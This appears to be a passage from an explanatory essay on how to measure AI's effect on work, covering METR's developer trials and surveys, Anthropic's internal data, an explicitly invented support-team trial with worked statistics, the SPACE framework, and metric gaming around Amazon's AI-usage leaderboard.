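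The 27% is probably imprecise too. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked how much of the work nobody would have done if Claude hadn't, which sensibly excludes tasks that a colleague would have taken on. But the answers were in bands of 20 percentage points, starting at 0–20%, so nobody could answer zero. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, a team with no new work would have scored 10%. The survey also asked for people's names, and those who like Claude may have been more willing to respond.

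Anthropic's usage logs give some support. Of the tasks staff gave to Claude Code, its coding assistant, 8.6% were small fixes that people say they would normally put off, such as tidying up code or building a shortcut. This figure comes from transcripts instead of people's memories, but it can't confirm the 27%, which also includes larger projects. Some of these fixes may make other work faster, so it would be wrong to treat them all as Cadillac tasks.

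People also did work outside their speciality. Engineers who normally work on servers built user interfaces, and researchers made their own data visualisations. Among staff in non-technical jobs, 51.5% of Claude Code use was for finding and fixing errors, such as network problems, and 12.7% was for data science. It's hard to tell from the logs whether a specialist would otherwise have done this work, or whether the results were as good as a specialist's. One engineer said Claude proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

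The Figma design trial is better evidence that AI narrows the gap between specialists and others. Stewart and colleagues found that product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, such as adding an option to a menu, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. The trial suggests that non-designers who already look at or edit Figma files at least once a month can do some design work faster. Because the researchers assigned the tasks, it can't show whether non-designers would take on this work in their jobs, or whether designers would be glad to hand it over.

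The results differ for ordinary office work. Kewenig and colleagues cite a large field experiment with knowledge workers in which AI saved time without any detectable change in the mix of tasks. They also cite a two-year study in which developers using a tool that completes code as they type did more coding and less project management. This shifted their task mix towards the core of their own job, and may mean that they worked together less.

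These results don't necessarily contradict the Anthropic survey. Staff at an AI company know the tools unusually well, and a coding agent that can finish a whole project opens up more new work than an assistant that summarises emails. Ordinary workers may also have too little say over their tasks to take on new ones. The Danish survey can't settle this, because its question about saved time didn't separate tasks that were new to people from their usual work. An experiment that sorts time into broad groups such as email, meetings and documents could also miss a change within a group, which is METR's objection to O*NET. For example, an accountant who now writes her own training materials would still be recorded as working on documents.

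At least for typical workers, there is better evidence that AI saves time than that it widens their work. The effect on the range of work may be changing as agents become more capable, and we can learn little about agents from the experiment that found no change in task mix.

### Recording what changed, and for whom

A firm that wants to measure scope has to start before it introduces the tool, because people's memories of what they used to do are unreliable. One method is to have each worker keep a task diary for a couple of weeks, noting what she did, for how long, and whether AI helped. She does this again a few months later, and a comparison group that doesn't have the tool yet keeps diaries at the same times. Categories such as "documents" are too broad, but very fine ones make every task look new, so it's best to fix the list in advance. The entries should be sorted by someone who doesn't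 know which group they came from.

For any task that wasn't in the first diary, the worker can also say whether, without AI, she would have done it anyway, a colleague would have done it, or nobody would have. The firm can then tell extra work apart from work that has moved between people. For example, suppose a writer needs two hours for a report and used to leave data analysis to a colleague, who needs four hours. With an AI assistant, she now writes three reports and does the analysis in an eight-hour day.

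| Work in the diary | Hours with AI | Hours if she did it without AI | Hours if its usual owner did it without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 5.25 | 6 | 6 |
| One data analysis | 2.75 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Uplift | | 100% | 25% |

Her uplift on new tasks is 100%, mostly because she would be very slow at the analysis by herself. Nobody would have asked her to do it without AI, so the colleague's time is a better guide to the firm's gain. If the colleague then spends an hour checking the analysis, the team works nine hours instead of ten, and the firm's gain falls to 11%.

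Researchers can also use diaries of how people divide their time before and after to estimate the elasticity of substitution. Suppose coding took a third of an engineer's hours and AI makes it twice as fast. The uplift on her old tasks is 20% however she rearranges her time. If coding falls to 20% of her hours, the formula from Cunningham's draft gives a gain in value of 20%. If it stays at a third, the gain is 26%, and if it rises to half, the gain is 33%. Cunningham warns against relying on a single elasticity when the time savings are very large, since people may ignore a task until it becomes quick enough and then do a lot of it.

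Work logs take less effort than diaries and don't depend on what people choose to write down. A firm can count the share of code changes from people outside the engineering team, the share of design files that non-designers create, or the number of ticket types each support agent handles. These counts are easy to misread if job titles change or people start using a different system. They also don't measure value, so the firm still has to check whether anyone used the file or kept the code.

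Logs of the AI tool are a poor substitute for either method. METR (2026) used transcripts of coding agents to calculate a daily time-savings factor for each person, dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. The factor measures uplift only on the new tasks people gave to the agent and leaves out tasks they did by hand, so it may be far above the uplift for the whole day. Anthropic found that the share of its Claude Code transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% in six months, but that share can rise without staff building more features in total.

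Researchers can also test whether a new task is worth doing. In a draft, Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding a small obstacle to each AI-assisted task, such as a five-minute wait or a tedious puzzle, and recording which tasks they drop. If people stop building dashboards when each one takes an extra five minutes, the dashboards were worth little more than the time they took. It's simpler to ask people how valuable the work is. METR (2026) asked 349 workers separate questions about speed and value. But people may overvalue their own new work, so it's worth asking the recipients too.

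## Can work with and without AI still be compared fairly?

The most reliable way to find out how long work would take without AI is to have people do some of it unaided, but that gets harder as they come to depend on the tools. METR (2026) had this problem in its studies of software developers. Its first experiment, in early 2025, gave a fairly clear answer, but in a follow-up that began that August, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR doesn't trust the result.

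### Slower, but feeling faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for the first trial. They were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used the AI code editor Cursor with the Claude models of the time. The developers were paid $150 an hour and reported how long each task took, including changes they made after a colleague's review.

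AI can change how developers write and divide up their code, so it matters that each task is defined before it is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Earlier field studies counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, and found increases of 14% to 51%. But a developer can raise these counts by writing wordier code or splitting one change into three.

Over 246 tasks averaging two hours, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed it slowing them down, but apparently they didn't notice.

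Screen recordings suggest that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and were idle a little more. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The AI also couldn't use what developers knew about their projects but nobody had written down, and developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to newcomers or to small new projects.

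Sixteen people is also a small trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic experiments do. The estimates range from tasks taking 55% less time to almost three times as long, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows people down. The trial is therefore weak evidence about early-2025 tools in general. It is stronger evidence that these developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work, because even at the favourable end of the trial's own interval, tasks took 2% longer, 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed.

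### The tasks that developers kept back

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on the follow-up, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with AI making no difference. METR thinks AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the data "very weak evidence" for how much more.

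In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has four tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All five take 28 hours by hand and 9.2 with AI, a cut of 67%. If she submits only the first four, the trial finds a cut of 10%, which is correct for those tasks but far too low for her work as a whole.

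Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. These were probably people who expected a lot from it, so their absence also makes the measured gain too small. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must have put some people off too. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason developers declined, but the trial can't separate the two causes.

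Other developers took part but were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to give up on the hardest tasks, the ones they complete without AI are unusually easy, and working without AI looks faster than it is. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take corrects part of this, but it doesn't help with tasks that turned out much harder than expected, which people probably abandon most often.

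Recording time also became difficult. Suppose two tasks take an hour each by hand. A developer starts an agent on one, works on the other while she waits, and finishes both in 70 minutes. If she reports an hour for each, the trial shows no gain, although she needed 42% less time. If she reports only the minutes she spent typing instructions, she leaves out the time she spent reading the agent's work or recovering her train of thought, and the gain looks too large. Whether the trial understates or overstates the gain therefore depends on how each person reports time.

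The same is true of quality. Some developers told METR that their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had AI. The measured gain is too small if they used AI to write more tests in the same time, and too large if the code was worse. Checking the finished code could show which happened.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. That seems right, but the gain in value may be smaller, because some of the tasks developers held back may be Cadillac tasks.

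*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's public data to explore how large the missing gains might be. Across all developers, AI cut time by about 6%. It cut time by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those in the data, which gave an estimated overall saving of about 20%.

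TFD presents this as a rough exercise, not a correction, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. The exercise can't account for a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two, because the developers kept such tasks out of the data. But the measured saving was modest even where developers expected to save an hour or more, which is some reason to doubt that the tasks they held back would all have shown enormous gains.

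### Asking people how much they gained

Surveys avoid these problems because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median answer to a question about speed was that AI made tasks three times as fast. Three other questions were about value, which can rise less than speed.

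For the value questions, people estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Someone whose work has become twice as valuable should answer two months, one half, and two copies or slightly more, since two people lose some time coordinating. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. The answers about months and fractions differed noticeably, although they should have implied the same increase.

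METR also gave each response points for anomalies, such as working time that added up to 150% or more, or value and speed answers that pointed in opposite directions. It removed the 10 worst of 359 responses, but only about a third of the respondents had no anomalies. The checks also cannot catch a consistent mistake, since a person who firmly but wrongly believes that AI has doubled her output will pass all of them.

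METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two more claims looked doubtful, one seemed to be mostly a gain in speed or quantity, and METR had too little information to judge the other two. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected.

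About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. They may have thought more about AI or held stronger views on it than the rest. Half of them regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more also reported larger gains in value. If heavy users were more likely to reply, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

The first trial gives a rough idea of how wrong such beliefs can be. Its developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. They believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the true figure. If the people in the survey were wrong by the same factor, a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.3. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor for other people, newer tools and a different question, but the calculation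 shows that the survey can't rule out a small gain. The survey respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in the trial had a similar belief at about that time, while METR was measuring a slowdown.

Experienced developers badly misjudged the difference AI made to their speed, even though they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and work that feels easier may also seem to go faster. Becker and colleagues list ease among the factors whose role is unclear. If it did play a part, some of the speed that people report in surveys is really a reduction in mental effort, which is a real benefit but a different one.

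METR also asked about people's willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which they would give up AI tools. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month, while the writers in Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment would have paid about 0.5%. METR's figure is consistent with the large gains people reported, but it is weak evidence. METR had a Claude model estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some answers came to more than 100% of the estimated pay. The answers also reflect only the employee's share of the benefit. METR suggests that a better study would actually take away some people's access for a month and ask employers what the tools are worth to them.

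### Estimates from transcripts

Another estimate of time savings comes from METR, which analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR estimated the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

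METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on each person's real gain, partly because they cover only work with the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall. Cadillac tasks inflate the figures too. In the sample METR checked, they made up about 47% of one person's estimated time without AI. Counting only periods with a typed message probably also misses some of the time people spent reading the agent's output.

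The model that made the estimates was another source of error. On 34 transcripts that METR staff also judged, its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of theirs, and usually higher. When several staff members estimated their own savings over a few days, all of their answers were below the figures from the transcripts, so self-reports are not always the most optimistic measure.

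The table converts METR's results to a common form, in which 1 means that AI makes no difference.

| Estimate | What it measures | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | Speed | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Same developers' belief afterwards | Speed | 1.25 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | Speed | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Follow-up, new developers | Speed | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Survey, early 2026 | Speed | 3 |
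| Survey, early 2026 | Value | 1.4 to 2 |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | Speed on tasks done with the agent | 1.5 to 13 |

Some of the spread in the estimates reflects real differences, because the tools improved during the year and each method covers different people and tasks. But the follow-up ended only shortly before the survey and the transcripts, and its estimates are much lower than theirs. The trial leaves out the tasks on which people expect AI to help most, while the transcripts consist almost entirely of such tasks. The true effect over a whole working week is probably somewhere between the two, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

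### Better ways to compare

Researchers can assign people instead of tasks, so that each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it and has no reason to hold back a particular task. METR points out that this makes refusals worse, because developers who dislike losing AI for half their tasks would object even more to losing it for all of them. This design also needs far more people, since it no longer compares each person with themselves. If the follow-up had split its 57 developers into two groups, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were at least about three quarters of a standard deviation.

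Alibaba could do this with thousands of support agents because it employed them and decided who got the assistant. But it ran the experiment in early 2024, when few of the agents probably relied on such a tool yet. The results were published in 2026, so they look more current than they are. METR notes that, apart from its own two trials, most of the relevant experimental data dates from 2024 or earlier.

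Researchers can also give everyone the same tasks, as the writing trials did, so that nobody can choose what to leave out. This makes the study less realistic, because a developer working on a stranger's task has no knowledge of the project. That knowledge seems to be one reason why AI helped so little in early 2025. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a set of about 50 tasks that engineers would repeat with each new AI model, at a cost of around $10,000 each time. To keep it cheap, the time without AI would be an estimate, such as 80 hours to build a simple program that runs JavaScript code. Any error in that estimate would carry over into the results, but models could still be compared with each other because the same error would affect them all.

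Higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a short time. The first trial's 246 tasks took about 490 hours, so at $150 an hour the developers' pay came to roughly $74,000. Such trials will get more expensive as AI improves, because researchers will have to pay for more extra hours for each task done by hand. Short trials also exclude long tasks, where agents may be most useful. METR had already asked developers to break up anything that would take more than two hours.

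By 20 November 2026, METR had listed no new trial of developers working with and without AI. Its latest experiment gives everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

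This pilot covers one task, and it measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI. In principle, researchers could link such comparisons together. If one model made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand, and the next made them 1.8 times as fast as the first, the combined gain would be 2.7 times. Statisticians build long price series similarly, by linking comparisons between neighbouring years. However, errors multiply along the chain, and people would still have to work by hand for the first comparison.

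A firm could do something similar with its own staff. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) suggests comparing heavy use of expensive AI with light use of cheap AI, which staff should find easier to accept than no AI. People estimate how long each task will take before a random draw decides which way they will do it, because those who expect to use AI will give lower estimates. The firm then compares each person's ratio of actual to estimated time under the two conditions. If tasks usually take three times as long as estimated with light use and 1.5 times with heavy use, heavy use has doubled that person's speed. Shore also advises mixing the two kinds of task over the same weeks and using the same working practices for both. Otherwise the firm may credit AI with an improvement that came from, say, developers talking to customers more often. Unlike METR, an employer can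 draw from the full list of assigned work, so nobody chooses which tasks to submit.

Work logs involve no refusals and cover whole organisations, but they don't record what would have happened without AI. They are best at finding side effects. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes logs that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. A trial that timed each developer's own tasks would miss most of this.

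Managers may be able to judge a change in their team's work better than the people doing it, and METR recommends asking them, or a company's productivity researchers, before asking individual staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an outside body should run such surveys and include people who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means. Managers have biases too. A manager who argued for an expensive AI contract has a reason to see a gain, and one who counts pull requests will repeat the errors in those counts. No study has yet checked managers' answers against a trial, as METR did with the answers of developers in its trial.

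A more ambitious approach is to measure whether the organisation reaches its goals sooner, rather than studying individual tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study in which METR examined Anthropic's internal test results, staffing, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Because METR compared the company with its own past, nobody had to work without AI.

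The drawback is that many other things changed over the same period. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but its estimate of the size ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't easily examine the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

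## How can one study combine output, quality, effort and scope?

A support team is a good place to measure several effects of an AI tool at once, because software assigns each agent the next customer in the queue. Agents therefore can't hold back tasks they don't want to do by hand, as METR's developers could. The trial described here and its figures are invented, although some of the figures are close to what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found at the American software company.

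### An invented trial

A company with 400 support agents buys an AI assistant that suggests replies. For two months, the company records how everyone works without the assistant. It then picks half the agents in each team at random and gives them the assistant for a year, long enough for a fair number of people to leave their jobs. Before the draw, it writes down five outcomes, how it will calculate each one and which tests it will run, so that nobody can later look through 30 measures and report the five that came out well.

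| Outcome | How the company records it | Without the assistant | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions per hour | Closed cases divided by hours worked | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Repeat contacts | Share of closed cases in which the customer returns with the same problem within two weeks | 18% | 15% |
| Task load | Average score, from 0 to 100, on a short questionnaire after randomly chosen shifts | 55 | 50 |
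| Turnover | Share of agents who leave within the year | 30% | 20% |
| Case types handled | Types, out of 12, that an agent resolves at least five times a month | 6.0 | 6.3 |

A repeat contact counts against the agent who closed the case, even if a colleague handles it. Otherwise agents could pass their mistakes on to colleagues, including some in the other group. Agents may also volunteer for cases that specialists used to handle. Those cases take longer, so agents who take them on would seem to slow down. To prevent this, the company weights each case by how long its type took before the trial. A data transfer that used to take 60 minutes counts as much as three billing questions that used to take 20 minutes each.

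Resolutions per hour rise by 10%. But a customer who comes back and gets help again counts as two resolutions, so a poor first answer can make an agent look more productive. Excluding the cases that came back, agents complete 2.0 × 0.82 = 1.64 lasting resolutions per hour without the assistant and 2.2 × 0.85 = 1.87 with it, a rise of 14%. Counting all closed cases would therefore miss more than a quarter of the gain.

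Turnover can distort the other results. By the end of the year, 140 of the agents without the assistant remain, compared with 160 of those with it. Suppose the 20 extra people who stayed are mostly beginners and average 1.5 cases an hour, while the other 140 average 2.3. The whole group then averages 2.2, which is 10% more than the control group, although the assistant made comparable agents 15% faster. The company can check for this by separately analyzing the first three months, before many people have left.

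### One index or several results?

Managers who have to decide whether to renew the licences will probably want one number. The usual way to get it is to put a price on each outcome:

$$\text{gain per agent per year} = w\,h\,g + r\,d$$

Here $w$ is an agent's hourly cost, $h$ is hours worked per year, $g$ is the proportional rise in lasting resolutions, $r$ is the cost of replacing an agent and $d$ is the fall in yearly turnover. If an agent costs \$20 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year, the extra resolutions are worth \$36,000 × 0.14, or about \$5,000. If a replacement costs \$15,000, the fall in turnover adds \$15,000 × 0.10, or \$1,500. The total is about \$6,500 per agent per year, provided there are enough customers to fill the agents' time.

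Leaving task load and case types out of this formula gives them a weight of zero. An index in points instead of dollars needs weights too. Suppose the company also tries a rival assistant that raises lasting resolutions by 22% but makes the work 10% more demanding, while the original raises them by 14% and makes the work 9% less demanding. If output gets 80% of the weight and task load 20%, the rival wins by 15.6 points to 13.0. With equal weights, it loses by 6.0 to 11.5. The rival scores higher only when output gets more than about 70% of the weight. The data can't determine the right weight, and a finance director and a group of agents would probably disagree about it.

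A company needs an index only if the outcomes conflict. Someone then has to weigh them, and I think it's better to write down the weights before the results arrive than to choose them in a meeting afterward. The separate results should still appear next to the index, along with the range of weights over which the conclusion holds, so that readers can apply their own weights.

An index can also count the same benefit twice. If fewer people leave because the work is less tiring, the $1,500 already includes some of the value of lower strain, and adding another $800 for the drop in task load would count that part again. It helps to keep separate accounts for the employer and the agents. Strain affects the employer mostly through resignations, sick days and mistakes, which the company can record directly. For the agents, an easier shift is a benefit in itself, even for those who would never have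 resigned.

Replacement costs raise a similar problem because estimates often include the output lost during a new agent's slow first months. If the company also measures resolutions per hour for the whole team, including newcomers, it counts that lost output twice, once in the team's resolutions and again in the $15,000 replacement cost.

### Testing many outcomes

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time with a useless tool. This probability is the p-value. A useless tool therefore has a one in twenty chance of passing any single test, and with $k$ independent tests its chance of passing at least one is

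$$1 - 0.95^{k}$$

If an AI tool has no effect and a study tests each outcome at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent outcomes and 43% for eleven. In practice the risk is usually a bit lower because outcomes tend to be correlated.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five outcomes, each p-value has to be below 1%. Suppose the p-values in the invented trial are 0.1% for resolutions per hour, 0.3% for repeat contacts, 1.2% for task load, 2% for turnover and 19% for case types. Only resolutions per hour and repeat contacts pass.

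Holm's method gives the same protection and is less likely to miss a real effect. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by five, the next with 5% divided by four, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Task load passes because 1.2% is below 1.7%, and turnover passes because 2% is below 2.5%. Only the result for case types fails, perhaps because the gain was small and agents differ a lot in the cases they handle.

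The turnover figure remains imprecise even when the test is passed. With 200 agents in each group, the 95% interval for a 10-point fall runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the $1,500 per agent could be as low as roughly $200 or as high as $2,800. A trial large enough to measure output well can still be too small to measure turnover precisely, because each agent can leave at most once.

### A government trial that measured three outcomes

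Few employers plan a study this carefully, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) came fairly close. From October 2024 to March 2025, it gave 3,549 office staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. DWP (2026) then surveyed 1,716 of these users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence about how long routine tasks took, their job satisfaction and the quality of their work.

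The researchers fixed their analysis plan before collecting data and applied a Bonferroni correction across eleven tests. They estimated the three outcomes together, using a method that allows for links between them, since someone who is pleased with her job may also rate her work more highly. They reported each result separately. Users saved 19 minutes a day, were 0.56 points more satisfied with their jobs on a seven-point scale, and rated the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

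The study was well planned, but its evidence is weak. Staff volunteered or colleagues nominated them, so the users were probably keener on AI than the comparison group, and nobody surveyed either group before the trial. The correction for multiple tests can't fix that, because it only guards against chance results. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in job satisfaction, since its interval of 0.47 to 0.65 is far from zero. The users' enthusiasm for AI is a likely explanation, and a stricter threshold would not remove a gap caused by enthusiasm.

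DWP presents 19 minutes as the average daily saving, but it is probably a saving per type of task. It matches the mean of eight separate estimates, which range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. The eight add up to 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour, so the survey doesn't give a reliable total.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether the researchers control for interest in AI. It was 11 minutes after controlling for things like grade, age and job type, and 19 after adding interest in AI. Their explanation is that people who are keen on AI would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot. But they asked about interest in AI after people had been using Copilot for months, so the tool may have changed the answers. The published interval of 17 to 22 minutes doesn't include this uncertainty, and it doesn't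 overlap with the earlier interval of 9 to 14.

The study measured quality by people's satisfaction with their own work, which is weaker than a blinded grade. Users also had a reason to rate their work generously, because they answered in the second half of February, licences were due to end in March, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping theirs. Mental effort came up only in 19 interviews, where many people said Copilot reduced it and a few complained about having to check its output.

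A cross-government experiment by Britain's Government Digital Service also tested whether Copilot improved satisfaction and task quality and reduced effort and time. It reported savings of 26 minutes per day, but that figure was not based on a comparison group. The Department for Business and Trade's own pilot found small time savings on most uses but no evidence that they had improved productivity. People in its control group hadn't noticed colleagues with Copilot becoming more productive. Some tasks, such as scheduling, took longer, and some of the extra time went on work that people did only because they had the tool.

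DWP could have learned much more at little extra cost. If more people wanted licences than it had, it could have drawn lots for them and surveyed everyone before and after. It could also have had colleagues grade a sample of documents from both groups without knowing who had Copilot.

### The SPACE framework

An employer can start with an existing list of outcomes instead of choosing them from scratch. The best known for software work is SPACE, which Nicole Forsgren and five colleagues published in 2021. It is named after its five dimensions, which the table applies to the invented trial.

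| Dimension | What it covers | Measure in the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How fulfilled and healthy people are | Task load, turnover |
| Performance | The quality and effect of the results | Repeat contacts |
| Activity | The amount of work, such as code changes | Resolutions per hour |
| Communication and collaboration | How people share knowledge and work together | None |
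| Efficiency and flow | Getting through work with few delays and interruptions | None |

Engineering Enablement's *Five years later*, an account by one of the six creators of their first meeting in person, repeats the main advice that employers should measure at least three dimensions and get at least one measure by asking people. The measures will sometimes conflict, which the creators consider useful.

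The framework is useful for finding gaps in what a study measures. Developers report asking AI questions that they used to ask colleagues, but the invented company doesn't record whether its agents still help one another. It could count how often agents consult each other and how often they pass a case on. SPACE also has gaps, since it has no dimension for the range of tasks a person can do. In the newsletter, its creators say they would now give more attention to trust, to whether teams still understand their own code, and to loss of skill.

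SPACE also doesn't supply survey questions. When Afroz and colleagues designed their survey of software practitioners, no validated SPACE questionnaire existed, so they adapted questions from earlier studies. On one question, more time spent writing code counted as higher activity, so a tool that wrote code quickly would lower the score. The typical respondent reported no clear change on any of the five dimensions, whether or not they used AI often. The newsletter cites another survey in which most developers thought AI had improved every dimension except collaboration. The two surveys covered different people and asked different questions under the same five headings, so it's hard to know which to believe.

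SPACE also has no fixed weights for its dimensions. Its creators suggest that organisations "rebalance the rubric" as their needs change, for example by giving less weight to activity and more to well-being. That is sensible for a discussion among colleagues, but in a trial it would let a company change the weights after seeing the results.

### When people start working for the measure

One of SPACE's creators says in the newsletter that activity counts such as lines of code are coming back with AI, although engineers have known for years that they are misleading on their own. The newest of these counts is the number of tokens used, which are the pieces of text an AI model reads or writes. According to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), technology executives were treating high token use as a sign of a good employee only a few months before companies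 began to worry about the cost.

Amazon's internal leaderboard, KiroRank, ranked employees by their use of AI. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them that usage wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching it anyway. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that it was a test version that only some employees had used.

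These accounts come from unnamed employees and don't show how common the cheating was. Still, Amazon seems to have accepted that something had gone wrong. According to The Decoder, a senior vice president told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and said the dashboard had created extra costs.

Token use was probably a fair sign of useful work with AI as long as nobody cared about the count, because people used many tokens when they had a lot for the tool to do. Once there was a ranking, people had a reason to use more tokens whether or not the work was useful, and a pointless task uses them up with less effort than a useful one. If ten engineers each use 10 million tokens a week on real work, and one of them adds 100 million by leaving an agent running on nothing in particular, the team's total doubles but its useful work stays the same. Economists call this Goodhart's law,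 the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The Amazon case suggests this can happen even when pay doesn't depend on the measure, since a ranking and worry about managers were enough there.

Amazon still uses such measures. The Decoder reports that it now tracks "normalized deployments", meaning AI-generated code that is actually useful. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of tokens and code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and complexity, but adds that they still correlate well with the results that matter. That may be true, but the best teams may also have been the first to adopt AI, and the correlation could weaken as soon as managers act on it.

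Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that the memo also encourages managers to compare their heaviest and lightest AI users and check whether the heaviest produce correspondingly more. Checking output is better than counting tokens, but engineers can also see from it that managers still look at their usage.

In the invented support team, the company should keep the same bonus rules for both groups, so that the trial measures the effect of the assistant and not of a new incentive. If it later starts paying agents for resolutions per hour, they might close cases too early or steer difficult customers elsewhere. If the bonus also depended on repeat contacts, agents would no longer gain by closing cases early, and Engineering Enablement reports that some organisations combine measures in this way. But because the company counts repeat contacts for only 14 days, an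 agent could still ask a customer to wait 15 days before getting in touch again. Calling a small random sample of customers would catch this.

Another option is to pick measures that do some good even when people game them. The newsletter's example is how long a new developer takes to submit a first code change. Even to submit something trivial, new developers have to set up their systems and learn how the team works, which turns out to help them later. In the support team, the number of case types handled might work the same way. An agent who takes only the easiest data transfers to raise her number will still have learned how to do a data transfer.

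## Why might national statistics miss these gains?

A company can choose which outcomes to record for its support team, but a national statistics office has to add up the output of millions of companies that make different things, so it has to measure them all in money. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services a country produces. Because prices change, statisticians have to separate growth in output from inflation before calculating productivity.

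### How better work becomes more output

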